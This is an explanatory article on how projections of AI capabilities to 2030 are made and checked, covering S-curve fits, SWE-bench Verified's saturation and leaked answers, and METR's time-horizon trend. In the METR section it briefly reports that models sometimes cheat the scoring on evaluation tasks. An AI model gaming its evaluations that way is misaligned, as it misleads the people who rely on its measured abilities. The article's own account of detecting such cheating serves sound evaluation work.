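# Projections of AI capabilities to 2030 and how reliable they are

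## What a capability projection is and how it is checked

A projection of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Research groups, AI companies and online contests publish such projections, and officials, investors and laboratory managers use them to plan. Many now run to 2030. One of the most detailed is *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development. Google DeepMind, a leading AI company, commissioned the work. *AI in 2030* projects that by that year AI will write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and answer open-ended questions about biology laboratory protocols.

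A capability projection can be checked only if it names a quantity, a value, a date and a way of measuring. Epoch AI supplies these by tying each claim to a test on which AI systems already show progress.

### Four kinds of milestone

The most common milestone is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model's score is the share it resolves. A forecast of the top score is easy to check because developers usually publish results when they release a model. However, no model can score above 100%, so a benchmark cannot measure progress beyond its hardest questions.

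Task length has no such upper limit. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon.

A separate measure, uplift, is how much better people do with AI than similar people do without it. The best way to measure it is a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the AI, so that any difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. If 20 of 100 people finish a procedure unaided and 30 of 100 finish it with AI, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, and a forecast has to specify which figure it uses. These trials are slow, particularly when novices work in a wet lab, where people handle cells, liquids and other biological material.

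The last kind of milestone is a broad threshold, such as AI that can do most jobs. It is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists definitions that range from AI that can do "most economically valuable work" to AI that causes a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; four researchers directed and checked it.) The review also separates three dates that forecasts often treat as one: when a capability first exists, when products and workplaces use it, and when it visibly changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be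 right.

### Ways of making a projection

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past results and extending it. Epoch AI treats this as the default and assumes that growth will continue unless it finds something that would stop it before the target date. The record is encouraging for inputs such as computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and extending the trend as of 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

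Capabilities are harder to project because the method works by extending past progress. While models score no better than chance on a test, the data don't show when they will start to improve. New techniques can also bring gains that a fitted curve doesn't predict. Epoch AI gives the example of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They brought sudden gains on several benchmarks.

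Other forecasters project how much computing power developers will have, then estimate how much an AI of a given ability would need, often by comparison with the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to project AGI in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. The weak point is estimating how much computing power a given ability requires. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in the biological assumptions can shift the projected date by decades.

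*AI in 2030* combines the two approaches. Its curves for individual benchmarks use only the date as an input, but Epoch AI cites growth in computing power as a reason to believe that the trend will last. It expects computing power for the largest models to reach 1,000 times the 2025 level.

The remaining approach is to ask people, which forecasters call elicitation. Surveys collect estimates from AI researchers. Contests and prediction markets pool the judgements of anyone who takes part, including superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy in past contests. People can weigh evidence that trend curves leave out. But AI researchers may not know how to forecast, superforecasters may not know much about AI, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. Markets also need a precise rule for settling bets. This rule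 narrows the capability being forecast, and a narrower capability tends to arrive sooner.

### Exponentials and S-curves

An exponential has a constant doubling time. If a quantity starts at y0 and doubles every D years, its value after t years is

y(t) = y0 × 2^(t/D)

Growth is exponential when each period's increase is proportional to the amount already there, as with compound interest. It appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

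A benchmark score cannot grow like that for long, because it has a ceiling. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve:

s(t) = c / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here c is the ceiling, k is the steepness, and t0 is the midpoint, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and rises fastest. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the formula is approximately c × exp(k(t - t0)), an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / k.

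For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint in year 6 and k = 0.693 has an early doubling time of one year. The table compares it with an exponential that has the same starting value and doubling time.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Logit of the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | -4.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | -3.5 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.2 | -2.8 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 12.3 | -2.1 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 24.6 | -1.4 |
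| 6 | 50.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 393.8 | 1.4 |

In year 3 the curves differ by about a tenth, which ordinary measurement scatter could hide. By year 8 they differ by a factor of five.

This ambiguity has already led to opposite readings of METR's time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR fitted an exponential that matched the data closely, but added that the early part of a logistic S-curve looks very similar, so without signs of levelling off nobody can predict when or whether a plateau will come. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to a later version of the data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve fits the points more closely than METR's, but this is weak evidence because it has an extra parameter and they judged it on the same few points they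 fitted it to. The two fits also minimize different errors. METR's uses the logarithm of the horizon, so early models with horizons of seconds count as much as recent ones with horizons of hours. Ge and colleagues present their result as a sign of how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own. New data can distinguish the two readings fairly quickly, because an S-curve never rises above twice its midpoint value, whereas an exponential that doubles every seven months, METR's long-run figure, would pass that level by January 2026.

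Ge and colleagues also explain how an exponential trend might appear when no single process is exponential. Suppose overall ability is the product of several techniques, each on its own S-curve, with another taking over as one levels off. They prove that if the midpoints of these curves are evenly spaced, the product keeps climbing steeply until the last technique passes its midpoint. In their fit, basic language models passed their midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning training would reach its midpoint in June 2026. If they are right, anyone who extends the exponential is assuming that new techniques will keep appearing.

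The table's last column holds the logit. For a score s, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it is

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 - s))

When the ceiling is 1, the S-curve formula makes s / (1 - s) equal to exp(k(t - t0)), so the logit is k(t - t0), a straight line in time. In the table it rises by 0.69 every year. A forecaster can draw a line through past logits, extend it and convert back to a score. Using the logit also helps avoid a common misjudgement about percentage points, which take longer to gain near the ceiling. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the climb from 88% to 95% takes about as long as the climb from 50% to 73%.

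Epoch AI follows this general recipe. It keeps only models that were plausibly the best when they appeared, and rescales scores so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing earns 25%, a raw 70% becomes (70 - 25) / 75, or 60%. Then it fits an S-curve against time. Other shapes are possible, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which relates scores to an estimate of each model's ability, tries both an S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The two differ most near 0 and 1, where only the S-curve flattens gradually.

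### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index, exp(-R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The uncertainty shrinks as a test gets longer, and the index approaches 1 as the gap approaches zero. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation.

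That count depends heavily on how the index calculates uncertainty from the number of questions. Suppose the top five models on a 500-question test range from 88% to 90%. If all 500 questions count towards the uncertainty, the index is about 0.36. Akhtar and colleagues count only the square root of the number of questions, to keep very large tests from dominating, which raises the index to 0.96. When they compared the two rules, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same category, though the ranking changed little. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it does not distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at a low level. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation, and a new technique may end it.

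Forecasts are easier to get right when a benchmark is close to saturation. If models now score 92% on a test, a forecast that they will reach 95% in two years can hardly miss by much, and it reveals little about progress. One response is to pool tests. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes an index that combines at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks.

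### Scoring a forecast

The simplest check is the point error, the distance between forecast and result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people. One question was about the best score on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks, which was 35% when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%, an error of 20 percentage points.

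Whether a 20-point error is good depends on the baseline. Someone who assumed no change would have missed by 47 points, so the forecasters removed more than half of that error. On the logit scale, they predicted just over half of the change. But an assumption of no change is easy to beat in a field that moves this fast. Extending the recent trend gives a fairer baseline, because a forecast that is no more accurate than the trend adds nothing to it.

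Many projections come with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Results should fall outside a 90% interval about one time in ten. An interval can also be too wide to be useful, since a range from 20% to 100% will contain almost any result. Epoch AI draws 90% intervals around its benchmark curves and warns that the full uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that progress follows an S-curve.

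Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability should occur. Respondents to the 2025 survey estimated the probability that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would raise its own risk ratings for its models in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action. Epoch AI reports that the median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65%, respectively, and that all three rises happened. The Brier score, a standard measure, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The score here is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. But three questions that all depend on one company's decisions are far too few to judge calibration.

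A long forecasting record also has limits, because it consists mostly of short-term questions. Sarma and colleagues caution that people who are well calibrated on next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated on the arrival of AGI. AGI has not arrived, so the only predicted arrival dates that can be checked so far are those that have passed and proved wrong, such as Moravec's date of 2010.

### From test scores to practical use

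A benchmark forecast can pass all these checks and still mislead about what AI will do for its users, partly because the tests are flawed. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly guessed missing answer options in the exam-style benchmark MMLU 57% of the time, a sign that it may have seen the questions in training. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, and a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law). Epoch AI acknowledges that this distorts comparisons between models at a given time. It worries less about forecasts over several years, because past benchmarks had the same problem, yet the models that solved them did become more capable.

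Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI contrasts the tidy tasks and quick feedback of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, with real research on millions of lines of code. Reliability matters more in such work. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step job right, independently of the others, it completes the job without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

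Putting a capability to use also takes time. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the longer study, forecasts that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025, because laboratory work and clinical trials take years.

Practical effects can also exceed forecasts. Respondents to the 2025 survey came fairly close on four of its five benchmarks, but their revenue forecast was too low. They expected three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error. Epoch AI recalculated the forecast with a corrected figure and threefold growth, the top of the range that many respondents seemed to have in mind, and still got only $19.2 billion.

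## The SWE-bench Verified projection for 2030

SWE-bench Verified measures how often an AI system can fix real software faults. In September 2025 the best systems solved about 70% of its tasks. Epoch AI extended the trends on this and similar benchmarks and concluded that AI would solve them by 2030. By June 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was above 95%, and OpenAI, which had released the benchmark, had already stopped reporting scores on it.

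### What the benchmark measures

Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that someone filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code. The issues come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose programmers have since resolved them. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and then edits the code.

The edit succeeds if the code then passes all the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should. The system cannot see these tests. Some of them failed before the human fix and passed after it, so passing them indicates that the problem is gone. Others passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the edit broke something else.

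OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark's 500 tasks were chosen. The original SWE-bench of 2023 included many tasks that were close to impossible. In one, the tests required a warning message with an exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and removed the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 33.2% on the cleaned set, compared with 16% on the original.

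Most of the fixes are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take less than 15 minutes for an engineer who knew the code, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Epoch AI notes that almost all the fixes change just one or two files.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and try again, so a forecast of the top score is a forecast of both models and scaffolds. On a smaller and easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on its scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores in the organization's own test runs improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process.

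### How Epoch AI fitted its curve

Epoch AI took its scores from public leaderboards and from the documents that developers publish with new models. It then applied its usual method, which is to keep only the record-setting scores, rescale them and fit an S-curve against time. Developers have not fully disclosed how they obtained some of their scores, but Epoch AI says the trend would look similar with the public leaderboard alone.

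For SWE-bench Verified, rescaling changes almost nothing, because random edits practically never repair a program.

Rescaling is harder for RE-Bench, the other software benchmark in the forecast, because nobody knows exactly how high scores can go. METR built it from seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 or speeding up a program that runs on a graphics chip. Each takes a person about eight hours. The system receives working code and tries to make it perform better. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 matches a reference result set by human experts, but scores can exceed 1. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 1.5, the low end of the estimates for the best possible average.

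With the ceiling fixed, fitting the curve only requires estimating its steepness and midpoint. To support this simple approach, Epoch AI cites David Owen's 2024 paper *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* and says that such curves are a familiar baseline, particularly once scores have reached the middle of the range. The midpoint can be roughly estimated once scores have passed 50%, but a few scores near 5% fit almost any midpoint. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached about 70%, which was high enough for a rough estimate.

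The width of the 90% prediction interval comes from the scatter of past scores around the curve and the uncertainty in the two fitted numbers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the interval is too narrow. The calculation assumes that scores will follow an S-curve, that its ceiling is in the right place, and that its steepness will stay the same.

Epoch AI concluded from these fits, and from interviews and usage data, that by 2030 AI will fix issues and implement features on its own, and will solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems. It presented this as a minimum. Real projects are longer and vaguer than the tasks in either benchmark, and Epoch AI wrote that even if AI solved both, it would be unclear whether engineers could hand their work to AI and only supervise. It thought that arguably no benchmark thoroughly covered jobs like building a new database from general requirements.

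### A worked example

Using the logit, a reader can repeat the exercise by hand with two data points. At the end of 2025 the top score was 80.9%, which TechInformed credits to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For the end of 2024 there are two candidates, both listed by Epoch AI: 55.0%, from an Amazon coding agent, and 71.7%, which OpenAI announced that December for its reasoning model o3.

Starting from 55.0%, the logit rose from 0.20 to 1.44 during 2025, a gain of 1.24. A score of 95% has a logit of 2.94, so 1.50 remained. At the same pace this takes

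1.50 / 1.24 = 1.21 years,

and the line reaches 95% around March 2027.

If the starting score is 71.7%, its logit is 0.93, and the gain in 2025 was only 0.51. At that rate, the remaining 1.50 takes about 2.9 years, and the line reaches 95% around the end of 2028. Whether o3 counts as a 2024 or 2025 model therefore moves the date by more than a year and a half. Fitting a curve to many models reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, because the fit uses only record-setting models.

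Both dates were too late, the faster line's by nine months and the slower line's by two and a half years. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June 2026 from Anthropic's documents gives 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5.

The pace itself had changed, as the logits show:

| Period | Score at start | Score at end | Gain in logit | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2024 | 33.2% | 55.0% | 0.90 | 2.3 |
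| 2025 | 55.0% | 80.9% | 1.24 | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 80.9% | 95.5% | 1.61 | 3.2 |

Extending the pace of late 2024 would have given a forecast of about 93% for the end of 2025, which was too high. (The first row starts from GPT-4o with a public scaffold, which may not have been the best system of its day.) The median forecast in a contest held at the start of 2025 was also too high, at 88%. Correcting for this by extending the pace of 2025 instead would have given a forecast for 2026 that was too low.

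Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the logit scale, which magnifies small gains near 100%. The step from 93.9%, the score of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, to 95.5% is only eight tasks, but it makes up a fifth of the logit gain in the last row. The raw gain is still large, at 73 more tasks out of 500 in half a year.

### What a lower ceiling does to the forecast

All of this assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If some tasks have faulty tests, it would score less. Epoch AI has estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks contain errors, which suggests a ceiling of 90% to 95%. To allow for a ceiling c, the logit becomes

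ln(s / (c - s)),

and the same straight-line method gives these forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Ceiling | Starting from 55.0% | Starting from 71.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.6% | 87.6% |
| 95% | 91.2% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 85.7% |

A curve that approaches a ceiling of 95% or less never reaches 95%, so it gives no date for when models will reach that score.

Epoch AI knew that faulty tasks could make a perfect score impossible, but expected little effect on the fit because most of its data points were well below any plausible ceiling. That is reasonable for the fit, but points that far below the ceiling give little information about where it is, and any forecast for the late stages depends on it. The choice of ceiling matters more for RE-Bench. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, although the second figure covers only five of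 the seven problems. With Epoch AI's ceiling of 1.5, a straight line through the logits reaches 95% of the maximum around March 2027. With a ceiling of 1.82, the average of the estimated maxima for the individual problems, the date moves to early 2028, still well before 2030.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

For a while, scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have hit a ceiling. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) points out that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

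They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task is to improve the handling of type hints in a Python tool. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs. The remaining seven tasks had assorted problems.

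If no model could legitimately pass those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The record of 80.9% would then already be 97% of the maximum, leaving the benchmark almost no room to measure further progress. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty tasks were holding scores near 80%, partly because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in its own runs.

Scores then rose past 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5%, which means it fails about 22 tasks and must pass at least about 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers judged extremely difficult or impossible. Better models may be better at guessing what a hidden test requires, for instance by following a project's naming habits. The engineers may also have been too strict. A third possible explanation, and the one that worries OpenAI, is that models have seen the answers.

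There is strong evidence that models saw some of the benchmark's tasks in training. The issues and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. To test what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or details of the issue word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and correctly identified the version of the software that had introduced it.

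OpenAI's own models were among those that had memorized answers, which weakens the suspicion that it abandoned the benchmark because a competitor held the record. OpenAI did not establish how many points leakage adds to a score. The spread of scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, suggests that leakage does not fully explain the results on Verified. In the R&D World table, the four Anthropic models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, from Claude Opus 4.8 (88.6% on Verified, 69.2% on Pro) up to Claude Mythos 5 (95.5% and 80.3%). However, four related models are a small sample, and Pro isn't entirely free of leakage either.

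OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability document released with the model, still had a section on the benchmark. The model scored 96.0% in July 2026. By September, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark from its list.

### The harder successors

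Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows what has taken its place. These are the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026:

| Benchmark | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes across many files in actively maintained projects | 81.2% |
| DeepSWE | 113 long tasks, newly written to avoid leakage | 67.4% |
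| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 engineering and science tasks on the command line | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 tasks from scientific research | 52.6% |
| FrontierCode (main set) | Changes that a project could accept without further editing | 50.9% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 very large projects, such as translating a physics program into another language | 0.57 out of 1 |

The models are not close to finishing most of these tasks. On FrontierSWE v2, the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on a single task, which is a different kind of work from a 15-minute repair.

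SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, is the exception. Its top score is now where SWE-bench Verified's was when OpenAI abandoned that benchmark, and it has risen slowly since Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% in June. A few slow months near 80% could mean that Pro is approaching its own ceiling, but they are poor evidence of one after the first half of 2026. The top score is also a poor measure of the field as a whole, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%, nearly 17 points below it.

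DeepSWE and FrontierCode also have some of the old faults. Anthropic examined its model's failures on DeepSWE and found that hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions for checking inputs more carefully than the reference solution did. On FrontierCode, any edit outside the scope of the request counts as a failure, even a helpful one. Claude Fable 5.1 makes more such edits when it has more time to think, so its score peaks at a medium setting and then falls. Anthropic has an interest in excusing its model's mistakes, but if the diagnosis is even partly right, these benchmarks also have ceilings below 100%, which nobody has measured.

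### A 2030 milestone in 2026

Epoch AI's projection that SWE-bench Verified would be solved by 2030 would be correct however early that happened. The early result therefore confirms Epoch AI's conclusion but doesn't show that it predicted the timing well. A research manager who planned hiring or training around 2030 as the expected date would have been wrong by more than three years.

The forecast was also much safer than it sounds, because any benchmark on which models score 70% and are improving is likely to be near its ceiling five years later. Extended to the end of 2029, the slower of the two lines in the worked example gives 97.1% and the faster one 99.8%, a difference of less than three points. But the dates at which the two lines reach 95% are 21 months apart, and a forecast of the 2030 score doesn't show that uncertainty about timing.

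A score of 95.5% shows that models can make small repairs to well-known Python projects, some of which they have probably memorized, but it doesn't settle whether AI can do what Epoch AI expected of it in practice. Terminal-Bench-Science is a better measure of difficult scientific programming. Claude Fable 5.1 solved about half of its tasks, up from 24.7% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports that any given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. A scientist can therefore rely on the model for some jobs and hardly at all for others, though the second group could shrink in the four years left before 2030.

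Forecasting how fast it will shrink requires starting again with new benchmarks, which have only a few months of results and unknown ceilings. Epoch AI's curve for SWE-bench Verified drew on a longer record, but the benchmark stopped being a useful measure of the best models less than a year after Epoch AI published the curve.

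## Task length: extending METR's time-horizon trend

Unlike SWE-bench Verified, METR's time horizon has no maximum score, which makes it attractive for long-range projections. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

The projection for 2030 depends on which doubling rate is used. If horizons keep doubling at their long-run pace, the best models of December 2030 will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person one working year. At the faster pace of recent years, they will have an even chance of completing a task that takes 94 working years.

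### From task times to a horizon

At the start of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR starts by timing hired professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable timing for a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

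The model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, reviewers also look for attempts in which the model cheated the scoring, and correct the results. METR then fits an S-curve. This one runs across task lengths instead of dates, and it gives the probability that the model succeeds on a task of length t:

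p = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(ln h - ln t)))

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, so its chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

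Time horizons are averages over many tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The seven-month trend and its revision

In March 2025, METR plotted the horizons of leading models released since 2019 against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

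| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. The recent trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days.

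The intervals for individual models are wider. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original tasks gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The revised tasks gave 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours. However, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

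### The calculation for December 2030

From November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, to December 2030 is 61 months. Starting from the original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 4.82 hours, a doubling time of D months gives

horizon = 4.82 × 2^(61/D) hours

With D = 7, the horizon doubles 8.7 times and reaches about 2,000 hours, or one working year. With D = 4, the recent pace rounded, it doubles 15.25 times and reaches about 188,000 hours. The table adds METR's other figures.

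| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon in December 2030 | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend since 2019 | 2,000 hours | 1 |
| 161 days | Trend since 2023, slow end of interval | 14,000 hours | 7 |
| 131 days | Trend since 2023, best estimate | 89,000 hours | 45 |
| 4 months | Recent pace, rounded | 188,000 hours | 94 |
| 107 days | Trend since 2023, fast end of interval | 810,000 hours | 400 |
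| 89 days | Trend since 2024 | 9.2 million hours | 4,600 |

Uncertainty in the starting point affects the forecast much less than the choice of doubling time. With a seven-month doubling time, the forecast ranges from about 760 to 8,600 hours across the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, a factor of 11. Shortening the doubling time to four months multiplies the forecast by 93.

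The date of a nearer milestone is easier to forecast. METR's original paper extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and put it in 2030. Claude Opus 4.5 was above the original trend line. If the horizon doubles every seven months from that model's level, it reaches 167 hours in November 2028. If it doubles every four months, it gets there in August 2027, only 15 months earlier. In a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors stands by the long-run doubling time and the extrapolation to one month, but not by the exact horizon of any particular model.

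### The first year of results

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon of any model at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best measured horizon at the time was about five hours, and slightly less than two doublings a year would bring it to a little under 20 hours. Cotra chose a higher median because recent growth might have been faster than that (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

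Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the exact number literally but gave weight to the results behind it. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. In early March, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

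That doubt was serious because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), and only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When METR added this model in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had no horizons for some newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

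Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing them.

METR's newest estimates, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

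Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.82 hours, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 16 hours for November 2026, and a four-month one predicts about 39 hours. "About a week" of work is about 40 hours, so the four-month line has been far more accurate so far. Forty hours is also at the top of Cotra's original range, well above the median of 24 hours, but far below the revised guess of more than 100. The match with the four-month line is less exact than it looks, because "about a week" is a round figure and METR changed the tasks in between.

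A predicted slowdown has not arrived either. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argued that the pace would probably fall in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. They could not keep up that rate of increase once reinforcement learning took a large share of their total computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase per year, though the forecast has another year to run.

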